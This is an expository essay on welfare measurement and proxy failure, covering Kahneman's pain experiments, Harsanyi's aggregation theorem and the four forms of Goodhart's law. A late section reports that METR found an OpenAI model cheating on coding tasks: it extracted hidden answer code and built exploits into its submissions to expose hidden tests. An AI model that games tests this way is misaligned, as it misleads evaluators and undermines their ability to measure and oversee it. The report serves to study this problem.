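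Including commitment in Bob's payoffs, as Binmore recommends, helps to predict what Bob will do. But the more of his commitments the payoffs reflect, the less we can learn from them about how well he is doing. *Rational Fools* instead replaces the single preference ranking with a richer structure that includes *metarankings*, or rankings of preference rankings. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but wish she didn't want one.

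### When people choose the more painful option

Even someone who thinks only of her own good can choose badly. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from *experienced utility*, how pleasant or painful the outcome is. The paper's example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

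Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, found a similar gap in people with ordinary memories. In a short trial, each of the 32 participants in the main experiment held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. This was still painful, but less so for most people. Half of the participants did the short trial first. Seven minutes after the second trial, they chose which trial to repeat, and 69% chose the long one.

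The participants had also reported their pain throughout, on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, the pain fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these 21 chose the long trial. Of the 11 who felt no significant improvement, only five chose it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 new people who didn't have to report their pain during the trials, 65% chose the long trial.

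In this and related experiments, people seemed to judge an unpleasant episode by averaging its worst moment and its end, and to almost ignore its length. If the 21 participants' pain peaked at 60 seconds, this average is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one, so they remembered the long trial as less bad. But the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another 30 seconds of pain, which averaged 6.45 if it fell steadily.

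Kahneman and colleagues consider several other explanations. The participants pulled their hands out as soon as they could, so they didn't want more pain. Most of them knew which trial had lasted longer. Relief was stronger after the short trial, so they weren't choosing the long one for the relief. People who see two such pain records side by side almost always prefer the shorter one, so the mistake seems to come from comparing memories.

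Doctors could use this. In a study of 682 colonoscopy patients, the researchers left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what had come before, and this group rated the whole procedure as less bad. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether doctors should cause patients more pain so that they judge the episode less harshly. One argument for doing so is that a patient with a milder memory may be more willing to come back for a test she needs. That would benefit her health, but it wouldn't make the extra minute painless.

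The experiments involved short episodes in which people had nothing to do, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people also make mistakes when they forecast how they will feel. They underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. Because of these errors, Kahneman and Sugden explore whether economists could evaluate policies by measuring experience rather than preference.

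Experienced utility is not the same as welfare either, unless pleasure and pain are all that matter in a life. Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that they are, and offer their measure for situations in which we have already judged experience to be a relevant criterion. Experience is plainly relevant in the cold-water trial. A mountaineer's case is less clear, because she might report more misery than pleasure on most of her climbs and still think, knowing all the facts, that they were among the best things in her life.

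### Is it good for people to get what they prefer?

The mountaineer fits the *preference-satisfaction theory* of welfare, which says that a person's life goes better the more she gets of what she prefers. The theory has much in its favour. It explains why friendship, art or prayer may do nothing for someone who is indifferent to it, and it allows things other than experiences to be good for a person. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its users any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

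Defenders of the theory can account for mistakes by counting only *informed preferences*, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. The economist John Harsanyi took this approach in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). The man with amnesia would prefer the safe toaster if someone told him about the shock. The people in the cold-water experiment would probably have preferred the short trial if they had compared the two pain records.

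More information would not make the committed Bob's utilities match his welfare, because he already knows exactly what he is giving up. Derek Parfit gave a purer example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man meets a stranger who has a serious disease, comes to want strongly that she recover, and never hears of her again. Years later she recovers. His informed preference is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that his life goes better as a result.

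The natural fix is to count only preferences about the person's own life. This excludes preferences about the stranger, but the rule is hard to apply to preferences about the people we live with. A mother's wish for her daughter to do well is about her daughter, but it may also be the main project of the mother's own life.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues instead that preferences are often good evidence of welfare, though welfare does not consist in satisfying them. They are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and know better than anyone else how to do so. A shopper's choice of lunch meets both conditions fairly well. Her donation to famine relief fails the first, and the choice of toaster fails the second.

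This view fits the cases better than defining welfare in terms of preference, but it requires someone to judge whether the conditions hold. A government or an adviser who distrusts a person's choices may also be wrong about her welfare, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. The cold-water results are a reason to distrust people's comparisons of remembered pain, but they don't justify overruling the mountaineer.

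### Harsanyi's theorem

If utilities do measure welfare, it is natural to evaluate an outcome by adding them up, as utilitarians do. Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the addition for granted, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi tried to prove it. His *aggregation theorem*, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), concerns gambles that affect a fixed group of people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises in terms of what is good for people, where Harsanyi himself wrote of preferences:

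1. *Individual rationality.* For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for her satisfies the conditions of expected-utility theory.
2. *Social rationality.* The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the same conditions.
3. *Pareto.* If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

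It follows that the overall value of a gamble is the sum of everyone's expected utilities, once we choose suitable scales for them.

A small case shows where the addition comes from. Suppose that Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 0 or 1, and let *W*(*a*, *b*) be the overall value of an outcome that gives Ann *a* and Bob *b*. One coin toss gives 1 to either Ann or Bob and 0 to the other. A different toss gives either 1 to both or 0 to both. Each of them has an expected utility of 0.5 in both tosses, so by Pareto the tosses are equally good overall. By social rationality, the overall value of each toss is the average value of its two results, so

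½*W*(1, 0) + ½*W*(0, 1) = ½*W*(1, 1) + ½*W*(0, 0).

If we set *W*(0, 0) at zero, then *W*(1, 1) = *W*(1, 0) + *W*(0, 1). The value of benefiting both people is the value of benefiting Ann alone plus the value of benefiting Bob alone.

An egalitarian would reject the Pareto premise in the same case. One toss is certain to leave Ann and Bob equal, and the other is certain to leave them unequal. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the first, although neither Ann nor Bob expects more from it. Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to deny the premise. The economist Peter Diamond argued against social rationality in 1967. Suppose it would be equally good for Ann or for Bob to receive a prize that they cannot share. Social rationality then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, though the toss seems fairer.

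In the original game, with the dollar amounts as utilities, a coin toss between the two one-sided outcomes gives each player 2.5 on average. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so by the Pareto principle it is better overall than the toss. It must therefore be better than at least one of those outcomes, but the premises don't determine which one, or whether it is better than both.

### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

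Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. The theorem concerns *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*, which we obtain from choices between gambles. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, and Harsanyi had not shown that these utilities measure it. Weymark had earlier formalised this objection, and his *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) explains its basis. Expected-utility theory is about how people rank gambles, while a utilitarian sum requires numbers whose differences represent amounts of welfare.

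Suppose two people each have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for 0, 40 and 100 dollars. If they count equally, Harsanyi's sum of their utilities is 1 whether each gets 40 dollars or one gets 100 and the other nothing. But suppose the welfare they get from these amounts is 0, 0.25 and 1, the squares of their utilities, and they are cautious about risking their welfare. They would make exactly the same choices as if their welfare equalled their utilities. Total welfare is 0.5 if each gets 40 dollars and 1 if one gets 100, so a utilitarian would favour the unequal outcome, while Harsanyi's sum ranks the two outcomes equally. His formula would add up the square roots of people's welfare, which gives priority to those who have less. Philosophers call this view *prioritarianism*, a rival of utilitarianism.

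Harsanyi rejected Sen's criticism, replying that Sen wanted us to choose the policies with the highest sum of utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare. Harsanyi thought this was an elaborate way to hide that we were utilitarians. Many economists already rejected utilitarianism on principle, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) observe that they tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it further.

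Broome begins his reply by questioning Sen's notion of welfare. In a passage that Greaves quotes, he doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of *how much* better one thing is than another, as opposed to which is better. If we don't, there may be no independent amounts of welfare for the utilities to measure. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed giving such amounts a meaning through how possible benefits and losses weigh against each other under uncertainty. Weymark concedes that Broome and Risse, in a later version of this proposal, identify a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think their proposal supplies the missing normative argument.

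Greaves goes further and argues that the dispute is mainly about a word. Suppose someone asks whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the side length and no if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. She suggests that talk about amounts of well-being was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to pick one permissible meaning, the one based on gambles, and prove something about it. He would have changed the subject only if "well-being" already had a definite meaning that conflicted with his.

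Greaves's conclusion is tentative, and it depends on how good the competing scales are. She discusses a few, such as counting the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, and finds none that is clearly better. But Kahneman and colleagues construct a scale that doesn't depend on gambles. They assume that a neutral period adds nothing to an experience, that improving any moment doesn't make the whole worse, and that replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. Given these assumptions, we can value an experience by assigning a number to each moment and adding up over time. If two hours of one pain are as bad as one hour of another, the second pain is twice as bad at each moment. A person's attitude to gambles with pain might not match these numbers. If it doesn't, which scale we call "welfare" will affect which policies have the highest total. Greaves could answer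 that we have only found another permissible meaning of "welfare". That would defend Harsanyi against the charge that he is confused, but it would not give us a reason to use his scale when we decide who should bear the pain.

### Adding Ann's utility to Bob's

Even if we use the gamble-based scale for each person, the totals depend on how Ann's unit compares with Bob's. Multiplying all of Ann's payoffs by ten changes the totals but leaves her preferences unchanged.

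| Outcome | Ann, Bob | Total | Ann × 10, Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 30, 3 | 33 |
| Only Bob defects | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| Only Ann defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 50, 0 | 50 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 10, 1 | 11 |

The highest total moves from mutual cooperation to the outcome in which Ann exploits Bob, and a factor smaller than ten would also do this. If we multiply Ann's numbers by *k*, mutual cooperation has a total of 3*k* + 3 and her exploiting Bob has a total of 5*k*, which is larger whenever *k* exceeds 1.5. If *k* is below 2/3, the highest total is the 5 that Bob gets by exploiting her. Mutual cooperation has the highest total only when we take Ann's unit to be worth between two-thirds and one and a half times Bob's, and the players' preferences don't fix that ratio. For the same reason, Greaves concedes that Harsanyi proved at most a *weighted* utilitarianism,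 in which each person's welfare enters the sum with some positive weight that the theorem doesn't determine.

One simple fix is to score each player's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1, which assumes that the difference between the two matters equally to both players. Ann's and Bob's payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 then become 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and mutual cooperation again has the highest total, at 1.2. But if Ann is rich and Bob can't pay for his dinner, five dollars surely matters more to him.

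We compare different people's welfare all the time, and there are several proposals for how to justify doing so. Harsanyi asked which situation an observer would prefer if she had to take over a person's tastes along with his circumstances. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that such preferences make better sense than others have supposed, but are still not a promising basis for comparing people's welfare. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest perceivable increment of happiness as a unit. This gives a definite unit, but a person who can perceive finer differences than her neighbour doesn't obviously have more at stake.

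Experienced utility also provides some evidence that welfare can be compared between people. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients whom Kahneman and colleagues describe, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. So people seem to use a pain scale in much the same way and to recognise one another's pain by similar signs. It would be odd to insist that two people who report a 7 and wince alike might feel different amounts of pain when we ignore the same possibility for heat and noise. The case for comparison is much weaker for goods that have no such outward signs, including most of what people want from money.

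### Counting Ann's gain twice

Suppose now that a dollar benefits Ann and Bob equally. Ann still cares only about her own money, while Bob gives hers a weight of 0.8. If we measure her welfare by her money and his by his utility, the totals are as follows.

| Outcome | Ann's money | Bob's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Only Bob defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ann defects | 5 | 4 | 9 |
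| Both defect | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The total is again highest where Ann exploits Bob. Each dollar she receives adds a dollar to her utility and 80 cents to his. Her dollars therefore count 1.8 times as much as his, as if we had multiplied her payoffs by 1.8. This is above the threshold of 1.5, which is crossed whenever Bob gives Ann's dollars a weight above 0.5. The more Bob cares about Ann, the more of his money a planner who maximises this total will give up to get her another dollar.

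If Ann cared about Bob as much as he cares about her, his dollars would also count 1.8 times, and mutual cooperation would again have the highest total, at 10.8 against 9. So the distortion comes from unequal concern. It favours people whom others care about over those who care about them, and over anyone whom nobody cares about. Envy has the opposite effect and favours the person who feels it. If Bob's weight on Ann's money were −0.5, the total would be highest where he exploits her, at 5 against 4.5 for mutual cooperation.

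The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that we should leave all such preferences out. He imagined a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Many residents who don't swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from her own wish to swim and from other people's wish that she should, and the theatregoers lose because fewer people admire them. Harsanyi's essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* is more selective. He excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, arguing that a morality based on goodwill can't require us to support them. His rule would exclude the envious Bob's preferences but not the kind Bob's, so the total of 9 would stand.

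Sen's distinction between commitment and sympathy gives a better reason to exclude some of Bob's concern. If his concern is commitment, Ann's five dollars do him no good, and adding 4 to the total for him overstates his welfare. We should count only his own money, which makes the totals 6 for mutual cooperation and 5 when Ann exploits him. If his concern is sympathy, her gain makes his life better too. Each of them then benefits, and we can count both benefits, just as we can count both a patient's pain and the family's grief.

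Dworkin's objection still has force in that case, but it is now about fairness. A hospital with one bed and two equally sick patients would produce more welfare by admitting the one with the larger family. Many people would say that it should toss a coin anyway. They can accept that the family's grief is real and still think that the other patient shouldn't lose the bed for having fewer relatives.

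Bob's concern may also be a mixture of sympathy and commitment, and then total welfare depends on the proportions. If sympathy accounts for all of his 0.8, the total is higher when Ann exploits him (9) than when both cooperate (8.4). If sympathy accounts for only half, Ann's dollars count 1.4 times, and the total is higher when both cooperate (7.2) than when Ann exploits him (7). Bob makes the same choices in both cases.

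## In what ways does a proxy fail when it is used to choose?

Suppose Ann is moving to a new city. She views a hundred flats and scores each one, and Bob rents the highest-scoring flat for her. Her scores are a proxy for the utility she would get from living in each flat. Flats with higher scores generally suit her better, but Bob may still choose badly, because a proxy that works well across all the flats can be inaccurate for the one with the highest score.

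Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail, which they call *regressional*, *extremal*, *causal* and *adversarial*. They imagine a regulator who can't observe his true objective *G*, so he selects states of the world in which a proxy *M* is high. Here Bob is the regulator, *G* is Ann's utility and *M* is her score.

### Choosing the highest score

The regressional form needs nothing more than noise. Ann's score depends partly on the weather, her mood and how many flats she had already seen that day, so

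*M* = *G* + *E*,

where *E* is an error unrelated to *G*. A flat with a very high score is probably a good flat, but Ann probably also saw it on a good day. By picking the highest score, Bob selects for both.

We can work out how much of the score he should believe. Set Ann's utility scale so that the flats' utilities have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Suppose that the utilities and the errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with the same average and variance. If a flat scores 3, what utility should Bob expect? *G* and *E* are interchangeable, so on average each accounts for half of their sum, and the answer is 1.5. If the variances differ, he should expect *bM*, where

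*b* = Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)).

With this value of *b*, the covariance between *G* − *bM* and *M* is Var(*G*) − *b* × (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)), which is zero. Because these variables are normal, zero covariance means independence, so the score *M* carries no information about *G* − *bM*. That difference averages zero, so *bM* is the best estimate of *G*.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 averages 2.51. Ann's scores have a variance of 2, so the highest averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The flat Bob rents has an expected utility of half that, about 1.77. If he could have observed her utilities directly, the flat he chose would have had an expected utility of 2.51.

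Choosing by score still helps, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, since a flat picked at random has an expected utility of 0. Looking at more flats helps too. Bob will be disappointed if he takes the score at face value, but he can avoid that by halving it. Halving every score improves his forecast but doesn't change which flat comes first. Adjusting each score for its reliability can change his choice if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose Ann saw one flat once and gave it 3, and saw another four times and gave it an average of 2.4. Averaging four independent errors cuts the error variance to 1/4, so *b* is 0.8 for the second flat and its expected utility is 1.92. Bob should prefer it to the first flat, which has an expected utility of 1.5.

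Manheim and Garrabrant call this form the most fundamental and say that no inexact measure can avoid it. The overestimate comes from errors in the measurement, however. If Ann's scores were exact forecasts and only later luck, such as who moves in next door, made a difference, a flat with a score of 3 would have an expected utility of 3, though it might not turn out to be the best flat.

### When errors can be huge

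Large errors are extremely rare under the normal distribution. A score of 10 could mean that the flat is worth 10 and the error is 0, that the flat is worth 0 and the error is 10, or that both are 5. The even split is by far the most likely, because two fairly unusual values together are more probable than one extremely unusual value.

This changes if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that their probability falls off slowly as they get larger. The Cauchy distribution, a standard example, is also bell-shaped, but about 3% of errors drawn from it exceed 10. If Ann's errors follow it, a score of 10 is more than 10¹⁹ times as likely to come from an average flat with an error of 10 as from a flat worth 10 with no error. A flat that scores 10 then has an expected utility of only about 0.2, and one that scores 100 has an expected utility of about 0.02.

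| Flats to choose from | Best flat's utility | Chosen flat's utility, normal errors | Chosen flat's utility, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.0006 |

If the errors in his scores follow a Cauchy distribution, Bob does better choosing between two flats than among a hundred, and with 10,000 he does about as well as if he picked at random. The more flats he considers, the more likely it is that the top score comes from a large error. If he knew this, he would reject implausibly high scores and choose a flat with a moderately high one.

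El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more general results of this kind. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the proxy further doesn't help the true objective and "strong" when it harms it, and show that which form occurs depends on the tails of the discrepancy between proxy and objective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply the idea to language models trained to score highly on a *reward model*, a program that predicts human ratings. Developers usually penalise the language model for straying too far from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors have light tails, relaxing this penalty allows utility to rise without limit. If they have heavy tails, some behaviours earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model's. The reward models that Kwa and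 colleagues examined looked light-tailed.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy and the true objective diverge, that strong failure is plausibly the default, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The first claim holds for someone who sees only the scores, but Bob could ask Ann to view the ten best flats again. With normal errors, her second scores would average about half of the first. With Cauchy errors, most of them would fall to near zero. He would learn something about the tails of her errors before he signed a lease, although only for scores as high as those he had already seen. The paper's argument is therefore strongest where a single mistake would be irreversible, and the claim that strong failure is plausibly the default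 still needs evidence about the errors of actual systems.

### Outside the ordinary range

In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the true objective well in situations where people have observed both, but choosing by the proxy leads to situations where they haven't. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this failure, and money can fail as a proxy for welfare in either way.

The relationship between the proxy and welfare may be the same everywhere but more complicated than the observer's model of it. Suppose that *h* hours of paid overtime a week change Ann's welfare by *h* − *h*²/40. Bob has only seen her work up to four hours of overtime. At four hours the gain is 3.6, so he concludes that her welfare rises roughly in line with overtime pay. If he then finds her the job with the most overtime, at 40 hours a week, his rule predicts a gain of 40, but the true gain is zero, and 20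 hours would have been best for her. The squared term was too small to notice in the range he had observed.

Alternatively, the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change at some point. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, *G* equals *M* plus one constant up to a threshold and *M* plus a different constant above it. Suppose Ann's welfare equals her income in thousands of dollars, plus a childcare subsidy worth 5 that she loses if she earns more than 30. As her income rises from 20 to 30, each extra thousand adds 1 to her welfare, but a further raise to 32 lowers it from 35 to 32. Measuring instruments can cause the same problem. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Similarly, on a satisfaction scale that stops at 10, two outcomes that deserve different scores above 10 both get a 10.

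Diminishing returns to money don't cause this failure by themselves. If every extra dollar does Ann some good, however little, the largest certain sum is still best for her. Diminishing returns do matter when Bob chooses between gambles or divides money between people.

Preferences can also fail as a proxy for welfare outside the conditions that formed them. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes addiction this way, treating dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, as a proxy for the value of an action. Many addictive drugs act on the dopamine system directly, so the user comes to overvalue the drug and neglects other needs. *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* (Sacco, 2024) adds that this system evolved where resources were scarce, whereas manufacturers can now design products to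 exploit it. If Sacco is right, a market that gives people what they choose could be making some of them worse off.

Not all economists accept this description. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988) proposed a theory of addiction in which an addict's drug-taking reflects his preferences by definition. John and colleagues object that this rules out the failure by assumption.

### Raising the number directly

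Suppose an experimenter runs the original game many times and notices that pairs who leave with 3 dollars each are the most content. To make everyone content, he skips the game and hands each person 3 dollars. But the pairs were content because each had trusted the other and had not been cheated. The 3 dollars were a sign that this had happened, so handing out the money without the game leaves out what made the pairs content.

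This is the causal form. A correlation is enough to pick out the contented pairs, but to create more of them the experimenter has to know what causes what. Manheim and Garrabrant call his mistake *metric manipulation*, because he sets the proxy and leaves everything else as it was. He could also interfere with something between the goal and the proxy. For example, a flat's quality affects Ann's mood during the viewing, and her mood affects the score. If Bob always takes her to a good lunch first, her scores will rise and depend less on the flats.

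An intervention that raises welfare can also destroy the correlation that made a proxy useful. Suppose good health raises both people's incomes and their welfare, and nothing else connects the two. Let health be *X*, income be *X* plus an error, and welfare be *X* plus another error, where *X* and the two errors are independent and each have a variance of 1. Income and welfare then have a correlation of 0.5, so a government can use low incomes to help find people who are doing badly. If a health programme then raises everyone to the same high level of *X*, welfare rises, but the correlation falls to zero because only the unrelated errors still vary. Selecting people by income would now find those with low welfare no better than selecting at random. If the government had handed out cash instead, incomes would have risen but welfare, in this model, would not have changed. In reality, money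 buys things that people need, but the benefit may be smaller than the original correlation suggests.

Regulators can run into this problem even if they understand the system perfectly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone chooses a site for windmills by its wind speed. The windmills slow the wind, and enough of them will make the earlier measurements useless. In such cases a moderate intervention can do more good than an extreme one.

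### Players who know how they are scored

In the adversarial form, somebody else has a different goal from Bob's and knows which proxy he will use. None of the examples so far involves anyone who wants him to choose badly.

Suppose one landlord owns all the flats. He can raise Ann's score for a flat by 1 if he bakes bread before she arrives, and lower it by 1 if he leaves the bins in the hall. He bakes bread in the flats that earn him an above-average profit and leaves the bins out in the others. A profitable flat that is worth 2 to Ann now scores 3, and a less profitable one that is worth 2.5 scores 1.5, so Bob picks the first. Manheim and Garrabrant formalise this by having the agent choose states in which his own goal multiplied by *X* is high, where *X* is the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the regulator's goal. A high product doesn't guarantee a high profit, since two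 negative numbers also multiply to a positive one. The landlord therefore relies on Bob's preference for high scores, which removes the flats with a negative *X* and leaves the profitable ones.

Players can also misreport their preferences. Suppose a planner will impose one of the four outcomes of the original game and wants the highest total utility. If he adds up the numbers that Ann and Bob report, Ann can get the outcome in which she exploits Bob by doubling all of hers. The planner might instead rescale each player's report to run from 0 to 1. If Bob cares only about his own money and reports honestly, Ann then has nothing to gain by misreporting. The outcome in which she exploits him totals at most 1, and the outcome in which he exploits her totals at least 1, so the best she can achieve is a tie between the two.

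She can still exploit Bob if he is kinder. The table shows the rescaled reports if he gives her money a weight of 0.5 and says so.

| Outcome | Bob's report | Ann's honest report | Total | Ann's false report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.86 | 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.4 | 1.26 |
| Only Bob defects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Ann defects | 0.29 | 1 | 1.29 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

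Ann gets 5 dollars instead of 3 by understating how much she values mutual cooperation. Her false report ranks the outcomes in their true order, so the planner can't catch her by asking which of two outcomes she prefers. He would have to offer her a choice between mutual cooperation and an even chance of her best and worst outcomes. Her report implies that she would take the gamble, but she would refuse it.

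A regulator who pays people for a proxy gives them a reason to look for easier ways to produce it. John and colleagues describe how French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for dead rats in 1902 because they feared an outbreak of plague. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid for tails instead. Soon people saw rats without tails in the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents started rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

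### A measurement that depended on cheating

An AI system can also find an easier way to get a high score. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks. Its measure, the *50% time horizon*, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time the task takes a human. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that this does not show how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

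METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as any attempt to exploit faults in the test environment or to use strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

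| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with solving problems that it avoided, and gives a value far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even 11.3 hours is not a safe minimum, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success.

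METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark results that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model either.

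### Are the four forms separate and complete?

Manheim and Garrabrant claim only that there are at least four forms, and that they often occur together. The METR case combines two of them, because cheating produced the high estimate, which also lay outside the range of reliable measurement.

"Adversarial" describes who causes a failure, whereas the other three names describe how it happens, so the adversarial form is not really a separate mechanism. The landlord exploits the noise in Ann's scores, and a model that extracts the answers raises its score without doing the task, which is metric manipulation. The name is still useful, because an adversary can defeat remedies that work against chance. If Ann views every flat twice and her errors are random, the average of her two scores is more reliable, and *b* rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But if the landlord bakes bread both times, the second viewing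 doesn't remove his influence.

The regressional and extremal forms are also hard to separate. John and colleagues suggest that the extremal form is arguably the regressional one generalised to relationships that aren't straight lines. Heavy-tailed errors fit both descriptions. As in the regressional form, the rule *M* = *G* + *E* holds everywhere and the error is independent of the true value. But as in the extremal form, only extreme scores become almost useless as a guide to the true value. The causal form is easier to identify, because it depends on whether someone intervenes. As Manheim and Garrabrant show, if Bob misunderstands what causes Ann's scores, he gets a regressional or extremal failure when he only uses the scores to select flats, and a causal failure when he tries to raise the scores.

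The list is also incomplete, because all four forms take the true objective as fixed, and using a proxy can change what people want. John and colleagues cite a 1940 study of bureaucracy in which the sociologist Robert Merton described how an instrument can displace the goal it was meant to serve. They warn that teachers and doctors whose work is closely measured may lose the will to do the parts that are hard to measure. Maier and colleagues mention recommendation systems whose suggestions gradually alter their users' behaviour. If the users' tastes change as well, better measurement won't settle whether to judge the system by their old preferences or their new ones.

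Maier and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur even with a perfect proxy. Training data, computing power and model capacity are all limited, so a trained system may not pursue the objective its developers specified. In their example, a program for recognising insects has learned to associate them with foliage, so it may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. Here the system fails to pursue the proxy itself, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's forms all involve a gap between the proxy and the true objective.

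### A single theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues argue in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that Goodhart's law and many related ideas describe one phenomenon, which they call "proxy failure". They use the term for any divergence between a proxy and a goal. A narrower definition, more convenient for measuring harm, covers only cases where maximising the proxy lowers the true objective.

On their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. This creates pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. Lincoln Electric, an American company, met both conditions when it paid its typists for each keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Oliver Braganza, one of the paper's four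 authors, had already argued in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors.

A proxy can fail even when the agents don't intend to exploit it. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns must race to reach one. Speed serves as a proxy for health, but natural selection has favoured newborns with exceptionally strong forearms, so a less healthy newborn with strong forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown more evenly.

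John and colleagues predict a pressure towards failure, but they don't claim that failure is certain. A firm that rewards the wrong things loses money and may change its methods or go bankrupt, which limits how far its indicators can drift. A proxy can also do good while people game it. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's six-hour target for emergency departments, notes that studies which found perverse effects of such targets also found real improvements. Regulators can sometimes repair a proxy too. In standard economic theory, profit directs resources to where they do the most for welfare, but it leaves out the harm that pollution does to third parties. A regulator can tax emissions so that prices include this harm.

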